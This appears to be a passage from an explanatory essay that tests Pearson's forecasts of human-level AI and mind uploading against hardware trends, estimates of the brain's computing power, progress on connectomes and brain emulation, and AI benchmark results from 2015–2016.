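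The BT timeline includes a hardware prediction that is easier to check. Neild and Pearson expected a supercomputer to exceed one exaflop, a million teraflops, in 2011–2015. TOP500's *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022) reports that Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the first machine to do so on the standard test, with 1.102 exaflops. The ranking appeared on 30 May 2022, more than six years after the end of the predicted period. A looser test would give a slightly earlier date. Japan's Fugaku, the previous leader, had a theoretical peak above one exaflop, although it reached only 0.44 on the test. insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) adds that, by many accounts, China had two exascale machines that it had not entered, one of them running for more than a year.

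The prediction required supercomputers to improve implausibly fast. The leading machine in June 2005, IBM's BlueGene/L, scored 137 teraflops on the same test, so performance would have had to double every ten months to reach an exaflop even by the end of 2015. It actually doubled about every 16 months from BlueGene/L to Frontier. Anyone applying the 18-month rule to BlueGene/L would have predicted an exaflop in 2024, two years too late.

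Over roughly the same period, the fastest supercomputers doubled in speed every 16 months, while PlayStations took roughly three to six years. Supercomputers kept this pace partly by getting bigger. Frontier, for example, has 8.7 million processor cores. A forecaster in 2005 who assumed one doubling time for all computers could have been nearly right about supercomputers but badly wrong about game consoles.

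### How much computing a brain does

Estimates of the brain's computing power vary much more than estimates of hardware growth. The reports of Pearson's interview give no source for his estimate that the PlayStation 3 had 1% of the brain's power. Combined with Sony's advertised speed for the console, his estimate implies that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, close to the 10¹⁴ that Moravec published in 1998.

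Moravec began with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because engineers had written programs that did a similar job for robots. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. As a check, Moravec pointed to Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with about a thirtieth of that power. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, but he gave no measurement of that fraction.

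Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain had risen a hundredfold since the 1970s. He first compared switching operations in the brain and in computers, and got 10¹². In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴. This last revision meant the computer had to be ten times as fast, and he now also wanted it to cost a tenth as much. His predicted date stayed at about 2030 because new data showed the cost of computing falling faster than before.

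Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, questioned whether Moravec had captured everything the retina does, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in lighting. Artificial neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully seem to need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure for the retina. Scaling these figures up to the whole brain suggests 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ operations a second, although Carlsmith was very unsure of these numbers.

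Carlsmith put more weight on counting the signals that neurons send each other. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. If each neuron fires once every one to ten seconds, the synapses carry 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for the effect of each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. After consulting more than thirty experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. He gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed.

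These figures are estimates of sufficient computing power, and less may be enough. Carlsmith compared the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to cross the river, though a better engineer might need fewer.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ calculations per second for matching the brain's performance and 10¹⁹ for uploading a particular person. He set the second figure higher because an upload has to reproduce the workings of one brain, whereas a machine that only matches human performance can use any method that works. *A real-time simulation of the human brain*, from the University of Manchester, estimates 10¹⁷ for a simulation, assuming ten instructions for each connection, but says the requirement "can only be guessed".

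The computing power needed for whole brain emulation depends on how much biological detail turns out to matter. Sandberg and Bostrom made estimates for different levels of detail, and AI Impacts (2015) reports the three that participants in their workshop found most plausible. A model that tracks only which neurons fire and how strongly they are connected needs 10¹⁸ operations a second. Adding the electrical state of the parts of each neuron raises this to 10²², and adding the chemistry as well raises it to 10²⁵. An intermediate model that divides every neuron into five electrical compartments would need about 10¹⁹, nearly all of it for the synapses.

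The next table applies the PlayStation calculation to these estimates. It starts from 2 teraflops in 2005 and shows when a console would have reached each estimate if its speed had doubled at a steady rate.

| Estimate of the brain's requirements | Operations a second | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | 10¹⁴ | 2013 | 2016 |
| Pearson, implied by the 1% remark | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 2015 | 2018 |
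| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 2018 | 2023 |
| Kurzweil, to match the brain's performance | 10¹⁶ | 2023 | 2030 |
| *A real-time simulation of the human brain* | 10¹⁷ | 2028 | 2036 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, firing and connections | 10¹⁸ | 2033 | 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, with electrical detail | 10²² | 2053 | 2069 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, with chemistry | 10²⁵ | 2068 | 2089 |

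Each tenfold increase in the estimate adds five years at the faster rate and 6.6 years at the slower one. Going from the lowest estimate to the highest moves the date by 55 or 73 years, even with the same starting computer and rate of improvement. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed bigger machines and faster growth, and their dates ranged from 2019 for the least detailed of the three levels to 2044 for the most detailed.

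A brain-sized program would also need enough memory. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. The PlayStation 5 has 16 billion bytes, about one six-thousandth of that total, so it falls much further short in memory than in speed.

### How far a trend can be trusted

Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip. In its general form, it is the rule that a technology improves by about the same percentage every year. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested this rule on the past costs of 62 technologies. They fitted it to the earlier part of each record and used it to forecast the later part. It did nearly as well as the best rule they tried, which links costs to the total quantity produced so far. Errors were larger for forecasts further into the future.

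Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly such errors should grow. In their simplest model, the rate of improvement varies randomly from year to year around a fixed average. A forecaster estimates the average from m years of data and projects it t years ahead. The forecast can then go wrong because the coming years happen to be unusually good or bad, which adds an amount proportional to t to the variance of the error. It can also go wrong because the forecaster has misjudged the average. That mistake repeats every year, so its contribution grows with the square of the horizon:

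variance of the error ∝ t + t²/m

The error is measured in the logarithm of the cost or speed. With 20 years of data, the formula gives 10 + 5 = 15 for a forecast ten years ahead and 45 + 101 = 146 for one 45 years ahead. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is about three times as large at 45 years as at ten. Random variation accounts for most of the variance at ten years, but more than two-thirds of it comes from the misjudged average at 45 years.

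Suppose, for illustration, that computers double in speed every two years, and that a year's progress typically differs from the average by a quarter of a doubling. The typical error is then about one doubling at ten years, which shifts the date by two years, and three doublings at 45 years, which shifts it by six. Moravec's estimate for the brain, 10¹⁴, and Sandberg and Bostrom's, 10¹⁸, differ by 13 doublings. If the model is right, a forecaster in 2005 had much more reason to worry about the brain estimate than about the trend.

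The model assumes a constant average growth rate, but in computing the rate has changed repeatedly. By Moravec's account, computers doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. A robot's computer in the 1990s ran at about 100 million instructions a second, a millionth of his figure for the brain. Closing that gap takes 20 doublings, so a forecaster in 1998 could have predicted 2018, 2028 or 2038, depending on which of these three rates they used.

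Moravec thought that doubling times might shrink further. He recalled that experienced engineers had warned in the mid-1970s that chips could not get much smaller, shortly before progress sped up. Similar warnings in 1996 did not impress him. The record up to then supported him, but doubling times in the later PlayStation figures were longer than any of the three he had listed.

### Hardware without a design

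If a PlayStation 3 had 1% of the brain's power, anyone could have matched that power by connecting a hundred consoles soon after they went on sale, but the result would have been a fast computer with no mind to run on it. The roboticist Alan Winfield made the general objection in 2006 that computing power does not amount to intelligence without a design for intelligence. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser, had taken a stronger view by the early 1970s. According to Moravec, McCarthy believed that existing computers were already fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

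Neild and Pearson seem to accept part of this objection in the BT timeline. They expected a supercomputer as fast as the brain in 2006–2010 and an equally fast desktop computer in 2013–2017, but robots mentally superior to people only in the 2030s. Pearson's 2015 date for machine intelligence falls in the window for the desktop computer, which leaves almost no time to work out what software to run on it.

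Moravec answered that progress in AI had followed the hardware available to researchers. A program could track a white line with a million instructions a second and follow a road with 100 million. Similarly, when computers performed ten million instructions a second, programs for reading printed text relied on detectors for the parts of letters that programmers wrote by hand. Once computers passed 100 million, the programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, which left less of the work to their designers.

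Carlsmith gives the modern form of this answer. Training a neural network turns computation and data into software that nobody knows how to write directly. But training requires running the system many times, so hardware that can run a mind may be far too slow to produce one. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero played about 5 million games against itself in training, while a person who played five games a day for fifty years would play about 90,000.

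The need for training pushes back the dates in the table. Suppose a machine performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is enough on Carlsmith's best guess, and learns as efficiently as a person. Giving it thirty years of experience would take thirty years. To fit that training into three months, its builders would need 120 times as much hardware. That is about seven more doublings, which would add about ten years to the date at 18 months per doubling. If the machine needed more practice than a person, as AlphaGo Zero did, the wait would be longer.

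Later AI systems support Moravec's view that hardware was a real constraint. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. BlueGene/L would have needed more than seventy years to perform them, so researchers in 2005 could not have trained GPT-3 even with its finished design. GPT-3 also depended on the transformer, a kind of neural network that researchers introduced only in 2017.

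Forecasters in 2026 still treat computing power as one of the main influences on the pace of AI progress. The AI Futures Project, for instance, pushed back its date for superintelligence partly because it allowed for slower growth in computing power. That adjustment shows how much weight the forecasters give to hardware, but it is not independent evidence that they are right.

A hardware calculation is therefore better for estimating an earliest date than an expected one. Pearson's console comparison could support about as much as he claimed in February 2005, "possible any time after 2015". Moravec's answer gives less support to Pearson's prediction about downloading, because training can produce a capable mind without reproducing a particular person's. Frontier already performs as many operations a second as Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation based on firing and connections would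 need, but only a scan of the person's brain can show which neurons connect and how strongly.

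## Evidence from mapping and simulating brains

No one has yet scanned a whole human brain finely enough to see how its neurons connect. The largest sample imaged in that detail is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, according to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They reviewed progress in five species and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They are not neutral, since one of them, Philip Shiu, owns a stake in Eon Systems, a company that wants to emulate brains, as the web summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025* discloses.

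### From tissue to a running model

The scan requires a dead brain. Technicians preserve the tissue's structure with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. A newer method, expansion microscopy, soaks the tissue in a polymer that swells. Light microscopes cannot separate points less than about 200 nanometres apart, but if the tissue swells to twenty times its width, they can separate points that were originally 10 nanometres apart. Dyes can then mark particular proteins, which electron microscopes barely show.

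Software then traces the wiring by lining up the images and following each neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together, so people have to check its work, which is called proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes before compression, enough to fill at least two billion one-terabyte disks.

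A connectome shows which neurons connect, but building a working model also requires knowing what each connection does. A connection can excite or inhibit the next neuron, depending on the chemical released and the receptors it binds to. Connections also differ in strength, and neurons differ in how much input makes them fire. Hormones and small proteins called neuropeptides change how whole circuits respond. The electron microscope images used to map connections contain little of this information.

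In an experiment on the roundworm *C. elegans*, researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the signals often did not follow the routes suggested by the wiring, because neurons also released chemicals that acted outside the synapses.

A model also needs learning rules, which describe how connections change with experience. Without them, a copy of a person might remember her childhood but could not form lasting new memories.

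The most direct way to fill these gaps is to record neurons in a living brain and adjust the model until it produces the same activity. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. The largest recordings in mice capture about a million neurons about 20 times a second, which gives 20 million readings a second. Recording every human neuron 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion readings a second. Zanichelli and colleagues think that physical limits will prevent researchers from recording whole mammal brains for the foreseeable future. They propose learning how structure relates to activity in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and using that relationship to infer how the neurons in a larger brain behave. Uploading a person would depend on this inference, which nobody has yet shown to work.

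The last steps are to run the model, connect it to a real or simulated body, and check it against the original. A good check uses recordings that were not used to build the model. It also tests whether the model reacts as the animal does when researchers switch particular neurons on or off. Behaviour alone is a weaker test, because a model can produce the right movements through different mechanisms from the animal's.

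### Worms and fish

*C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers published its connectome in 1986 after fifteen years' work. About ten more worms have been mapped since. If mapping the wiring were the main obstacle to emulating a brain, somebody should have emulated the worm's long ago.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began around 2011, built a model worm that could crawl but not find food or learn. BAAIWorm, a more advanced model from 2024, connects a simulated nervous system to a simulated body and surroundings. It moves towards a chemical signal in a realistic zigzag, but it contains only 136 of the worm's neurons and reproduces no other behaviour.

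Other researchers trained neural networks to predict the worm's brain activity from recordings of 284 animals, without modeling the underlying biology. The networks could predict activity about 20 seconds ahead. The researchers estimated that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms, based on how quickly errors fell as the amount of data grew.

Critics of brain emulation often point to the worm, which has still not been emulated forty years after its connectome was finished. Schons answers in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that the worm is harder to study than its size suggests, because it twists as it crawls and its neurons are difficult to follow under a microscope. The best recordings capture about half the neurons when the worm is held still and less than a third when it moves freely. This difficulty explains the delay fairly well, but it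 also counts against forecasts that treat a finished connectome as a sign that emulation is close.

Zebrafish larvae are easier to record because they are transparent. They have about 100,000 neurons, and one team recorded over 70,000 of them in one fish for two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. The microscope took about one reading a second, roughly a hundred times too slow to follow the fastest neurons. The team then scanned the same fish's brain, and in early 2026 Schons expected the connectome within the year. It would be the first map of a whole vertebrate brain that researchers could compare with recorded activity from the same brain.

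Existing fish models cover much less. One combines a simplified visual circuit with a simulated body and can hold its position in moving water by sight, as a real larva does. Its builders also put it in a swimming robot. The model does not hunt, learn or recognise other fish.

### The fruit fly

The fruit fly's brain is the largest with a complete connectome. In October 2024, the FlyWire Consortium published a map of 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections in an adult female. Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a working model of the brain. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the total, which decays over time, passes a threshold. The researchers guessed from images of the brain whether each neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours.

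When researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. The model also predicted which neurons take part in grooming the antennae. The model contained very little information beyond the wiring, so this is good evidence that wiring alone explains some behaviour. But as Schons points out, most of the model brain stayed inactive during the feeding test, and the model could not fly, court or learn.

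FlyWire's map covered only the fly's brain. A newer map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, adds the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, for a total of about 160,000 neurons, as AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (2026) reports. In the new map, the neurons that control a body part get their strongest input from sensory neurons in the same part. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, brain regions associated with cognition have only weak, scattered connections to these local loops. If human bodies work in a similar way, an emulation of the brain alone would leave out part of what controls behaviour.

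In March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and ate. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more modest achievement, in which the company joined Shiu's brain model to an existing simulation of the fly's body. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds, and the program moves the body according to the activity of a few neurons that normally send it commands.

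The brain model only sends commands like "forward" or "left". A controller that other software had already trained to imitate a walking fly turns those commands into walking. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. The video also shows activity in the visual system, which Eon calls "somewhat decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026), an essay on the blog Preserving Hope, argues that replacing the connectome with three rules could produce much the same video: groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. Andregg replied to critics that uploading comes in degrees. The essay objects that, by that standard, Shiu's model would have been a partial upload before Eon worked with it, and so would any brain model that uses real wiring.

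In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a fly's body and trained a neural network to translate between them. The fly walked, although worms have no legs. This showed that realistic movement is poor evidence that a model brain is doing what a real brain does.

It was not an exact test of Eon's system, because Brunton's team trained the link between brain and body, whereas Eon says it set its own by hand. The paper's reviewers also wanted a comparison with a randomly wired network. One noted that worms crawl in rhythmic waves, so the worm's wiring might have supplied a rhythm useful for walking. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, accepted part of the criticism. He told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that the virtual fly was not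 a "full blown copy" and that "digital twin" might be a better name. Carboncopies responded to the episode by calling for agreed definitions and success criteria.

### Mice and people

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, about 500 times as many as a fly. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of its brain. The sample contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. People have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. The researchers had also recorded activity in the same tissue while the mouse was alive. Models of the mouse brain cover single regions, such as a column of 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex, and their builders infer much of the wiring from statistics.

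The human sample comes from the temporal cortex. It contains about 16,000 neurons, of which researchers have fully proofread 104.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring imaged at synaptic resolution | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Whole nervous system, about ten animals | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain, tracing unfinished in 2025 | About 80% |
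| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ (0.2%) | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ (0.00007%) | Small local samples |

A simulation can have as many neurons as a human brain without this data. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. The program simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of normal speed, which would take about ten hours. Since nobody has a human connectome, the researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single neurons. They also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth as many as a real neuron has. The simulation shows that computers can handle a network of that size, but it doesn't reproduce any person's memories or skills.

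### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The date of one well-known forecast of a simulated human brain has already passed. In July 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. He said that if he succeeded, a hologram would come and talk to the audience. Markram led the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, which was building a detailed model of a small piece of rat cortex. The project had started in 2005 with one of IBM's Blue Gene supercomputers.

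His team published that model in 2015. It contained about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of tissue and reproduced several patterns of activity that other researchers had seen in experiments. A human brain has nearly three million times as many neurons. The date passed in 2019 without a simulated human brain or a hologram.

By then, Markram had also helped win European Union support for the Human Brain Project, which started in 2013 with a planned budget of about a billion euros over ten years. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 criticising its narrow aims and its management, and the project removed Markram from its leadership the next year. By the time it ended in 2023, it had produced brain atlases, software and shared computing services for researchers, but no emulation of a human brain.

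The hologram in Markram's prediction implied a brain that could hold a conversation. Judged generously, by network size alone, the Fudan simulation could be said to have fulfilled the prediction five years late. The rat model was a real achievement, but going from there to a person required bigger computers and data that nobody knew how to collect. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* calls Blue Brain a "failed" mega-project and sees it as a warning that adding biological detail to a model may not make it work.

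### The cost of a connectome

The worm's first connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost in recent zebrafish projects at about $100 per neuron. Schons estimates that the cost per neuron must fall to about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human for either connectome to cost around a billion dollars.

The cost fell by a factor of 165 between 1986 and 2025, so it halved about every five years. At that rate, falling from $100 to one cent would take another 13 halvings, or about 70 years, and would finish around 2095. This extrapolation is crude because it relies on only two data points, and neurons in mammals are larger and harder to trace than those in fish. The cost could also fall much faster, because a single invention can reduce it as much as several decades of gradual improvement.

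In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what it would take to map a whole mouse brain. According to Schons, it expected imaging to cost $200–300 million and proofreading to cost $7–21 billion. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years, and the whole project could take up to 17 years.

Proofreading is expensive because a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more to check, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron. At that rate, 70 million mouse neurons would require 1.4 million years of full-time work. Wellcome's estimate works out to $100–300 per neuron, so it must already be based on much faster checking.

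In 2025, Google Research released PATHFINDER, a program trained on thousands of corrected neurons to recognise plausible ones. Schons says it cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make tracing easier by giving each neuron its own combination of coloured protein labels. Schons thinks that with these tools and expansion microscopy, a mouse connectome could take about five years and cost $100 million, though elsewhere in his essay he estimates that the first one would cost in the low hundreds of millions.

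If the whole cost per neuron fell by a factor of 80, the date extrapolated above would move from 2095 to about 2062. The cost would fall by less than that, because better proofreading does not make microscopes cheaper. Schons estimates that even with proofreading almost fully automated, the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices.

The US National Institutes of Health launched a programme in 2023 that will test some of these hopes. It aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for mapping a whole one by 2033. Eon, by contrast, wants to emulate an entire mouse brain within two years, by 2028, according to Techyes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026).

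### Models that turn progress into dates

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap divided brain emulation into its component technologies and described what each would need. They concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if models of neurons' electrical activity are detailed enough, and emulation of small mammals one or two decades earlier. These dates came mainly from trends in computing. The roadmap covered the problems of scanning and interpretation at length, but had no comparable trend for predicting when they would be solved.

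In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, Eth, Foust and Whale looked ahead to 2063. They built four scenarios from the two factors they considered most uncertain, which were progress on tiny neural probes and whether the groups developing emulation would cooperate or compete. They thought the most likely scenario was one in which emulation succeeds. They didn't give a probability for each year, so no one can calculate a Brier score for their forecast.

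Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, did produce such probabilities. A Monte Carlo model draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, works out the result, and repeats the process many times. The share of runs in which an event has happened by a given year is the model's probability for that year. Sandberg's model assumes that emulation arrives when the last of three requirements is ready:

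arrival = the latest of (hardware, scanning, neuroscience)

To estimate when the hardware will be ready, the model randomly picks a level of biological detail, from a range centred on detailed electrical models of neurons, and converts it into a required computing speed. It also randomly picks a budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It predicts prices by fitting an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, to a random sample of historical computing data. The model counts the hardware as ready when the budget can buy the required speed.

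For the other two requirements, scanning and neuroscience, the model randomly picks a year within the next 30 when serious research begins. Scanning usually takes about ten years from then, with a standard deviation of ten. The time for neuroscience has a standard deviation of 30 years because Sandberg saw no good way to estimate how long it would take to interpret a scan.

He ran the model 100,000 times. Among the runs in which emulation ever arrives, half have it by 2064. He also tried another set of historical data and a curve that never levels off:

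| Hardware trend | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by | Runs in which hardware never suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, main data | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% |
| S-curve, older data | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% |
| Exponential curve | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | None |

The choice of curve makes the largest difference to the predicted date. The exponential curve puts emulation about fifty years later than the S-curve, even though only the S-curve limits computing power. This is because the exponential curve follows the slower average growth of the whole historical record, while the S-curve can follow the faster growth after 2000 before it flattens.

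The percentages in the first two rows leave out the runs in which emulation never happens. By interpolation, the main version gives just under a 20% chance of emulation by 2050 if it ever arrives, or about 15% when the failed runs are counted. The older data gives about 31%, which also falls to about 15% when the failed runs are counted. With the exponential curve, the chance by 2050 is close to zero. However, Sandberg warned against taking the share of failed runs seriously, and all three versions assume that the problem of interpreting a scan can be solved.

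Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of the runs in the main version, neuroscience in 35%, and scanning in 8%. Schons instead thinks the main difficulty is getting enough data to set up a brain model correctly. He estimates that running a simple human-scale model would take about 20,000 modern graphics processors, and that moving data between them would be a bigger problem than the calculations.

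Sandberg's model probably makes scanning too easy. It limits the budget for computing but leaves out the cost of a scan, which Schons puts at about $100 billion with today's equipment. The model also seems to make scanning possible too soon. If serious research began with the NIH programme of 2023, a typical run of the model produces a scanned human brain around 2033, the year in which the people running the programme hope to be ready to map a mouse brain.

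Sandberg described the results as mostly his own guesses, to be taken with "a great deal of salt". The model still helps in judging how much slow progress matters. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, he expected plenty of warning, because researchers would emulate smaller animals first. If neuroscience is last, success could come suddenly after years when the field seemed stuck. The lack of an emulated worm is therefore stronger evidence against an early date for someone who expects gradual progress through larger animals than for someone who expects sudden success.

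Schons's estimate relies on the judgement of specialists. After speaking to more than 50 researchers, he gave these figures:

| Emulation | Date | Cost | His margin for error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | Three to eight years from 2026 | About $100 million | Not given |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Ten more years, ten times the cost |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | 20 to 50 more years, ten times the cost |

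He calls the budgets and dates for the human brain optimistic, and says the mouse and human estimates depend on success with a small animal. The human budget is lower than the $100 billion he estimates for a connectome alone at present equipment prices, so it depends on further savings. With his margin for error, the human date could be as late as the 2090s.

Emulating a human brain in the late 2040s would fit Pearson's prediction of 2050 only if the brain did not have to be a particular person's. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, which would produce a generic brain without one person's memories and character. He considers copying a particular person a further, more speculative step and gives no date for it.

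His first milestone is the easiest to check. If nobody has produced a well-tested emulation of a fly or a larval fish by 2034, his later dates should move further into the future. A successful emulation would show how much biological detail is needed, which is one of the largest uncertainties in both his estimate and Sandberg's.

### How much AI could shorten the work

Pearson expected smart machines some thirty years before the first upload, which would give them time to help develop uploading. AI already traces neurons, finds errors and predicts brain activity. More capable systems could write analysis software, design microscopes and choose which experiments to run. Someone who expects superintelligence around 2030 could reasonably think estimates based on the past pace of neuroscience are far too late.

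Schons expects AI to speed up some steps enormously but doubts that these gains will multiply across the whole process. Researchers have to prepare tissue, let chemicals soak in, cut slices and operate equipment, and many steps have to wait for earlier ones. If a project has ten consecutive one-year steps and AI makes seven of them ten times faster, the project still takes 3.7 years, because the other three take as long as before.

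More money would ease some of these physical limits. Wellcome's plan for the mouse needed 20 microscopes for five years, and 100 microscopes could take the same images in one. Other steps are harder to speed up with money. The team that recorded and scanned the same zebrafish needed about five years and hundreds of attempts, and often had to learn from one failure before trying again. An AI system that chose better experiments could reduce the number of attempts, but it could not shorten a study of how a brain changes over a month of learning.

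AI could save the most time for forecasters who expect emulation to be slow. At the late end of Schons's range, a human emulation is about 70 years away at the present pace. If AI shortened that work in the same proportion as the ten-step project, it would take 26 years and finish around 2052. A forecaster with that timeline would therefore need to assume a somewhat larger speed-up, starting immediately, to expect even a generic human emulation by 2050.

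## What machines could do in 2015, in 2020 and now

Pearson's date for machine intelligence has passed, so anyone can check it against the machines of that time. Because the 2002 prediction was that computers would catch up with humans in "overall intelligence", a fair check has to include broad tests as well as the contests that made the news.

### Successes in 2015 and 2016

In late 2015, a Microsoft neural network sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. With five guesses per photograph, it missed the right category 3.6% of the time, compared with about 5% for a researcher who had practised the task. Earlier that year, DeepMind published a program that learned 49 Atari video games from the screen image and the score. On 29 of them, it reached more than three-quarters of a professional games tester's score. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players,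 by four games to one.

Each system could do only one kind of task. AlphaGo could not sort photographs, and DeepMind had to train its Atari program afresh for every game. The program scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. After AlphaGo's win, *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016) asked whether machines were really getting smarter or had only mastered certain classes of problem.

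### Science questions and pronouns

Schoenick and her colleagues worked at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which had just run a competition to build programs that could answer science questions for American eighth-graders (aged 13 or 14). The institute licensed 5,083 multiple-choice questions with four options each. It gave entrants 2,500 for training and hid the other 2,583 among thousands of fake questions so that nobody could answer them by hand.

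Of the 780 teams that took part, 170 submitted a final program, and the best scored 59.31%. Random guessing would score 25%, and a simple search of Wikipedia scored 40.7%. A program that could answer 46% of the questions and guessed at random on the rest would have done as well as the winner. Chaim Linhart, who wrote the winning program, estimated that text search alone could score 55%. The remaining points came from clues such as the length of an answer. The top three programs all missed a question whose answer was that a star looks brighter from nearby. Schoenick and colleagues reported no human score, but 59% is usually a failing grade in American schools.

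The Winograd Schema Challenge tested whether a program could use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", the word "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", it means the suitcase. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed pairs of sentences like these as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. The examiner picked one sentence from each pair at random, so a program that always chose the noun nearest the pronoun would be right only half the time.

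*The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* describes the only time the challenge ran as a competition, in 2016. The first round had 60 pronoun problems, mostly from books, and the second would have used Levesque's pairs. A program needed at least 90% in both rounds to win $25,000. Six programs entered, and none reached the second round. The best scored 48%, or 58% after the organisers corrected a punctuation fault in the input.

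The organisers had tested a larger set of questions on 21 volunteers, as they reported in *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016). The volunteers averaged 91% on the pronoun problems in that set, where random guessing would have scored 44%. They agreed with the intended answers almost 97% of the time on the 60 problems used in the contest, but the organisers had chosen those problems partly because people agreed on them. The volunteers were mostly computer science students, and two-thirds were not native English speakers, so they do not represent people in general. Even so, the best program's score was much closer to that of random guessing than to the volunteers' average.

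### A robot applies to university

The Todai Robot project did much better. Japan's National Institute of Informatics started it in 2011 to see whether a machine could pass the entrance exam of the University of Tokyo, or Todai. The project aimed to succeed by 2021, according to a magazine published by the Government of Japan (2016). The "robot" was a collection of programs, and different teams worked on different subjects.

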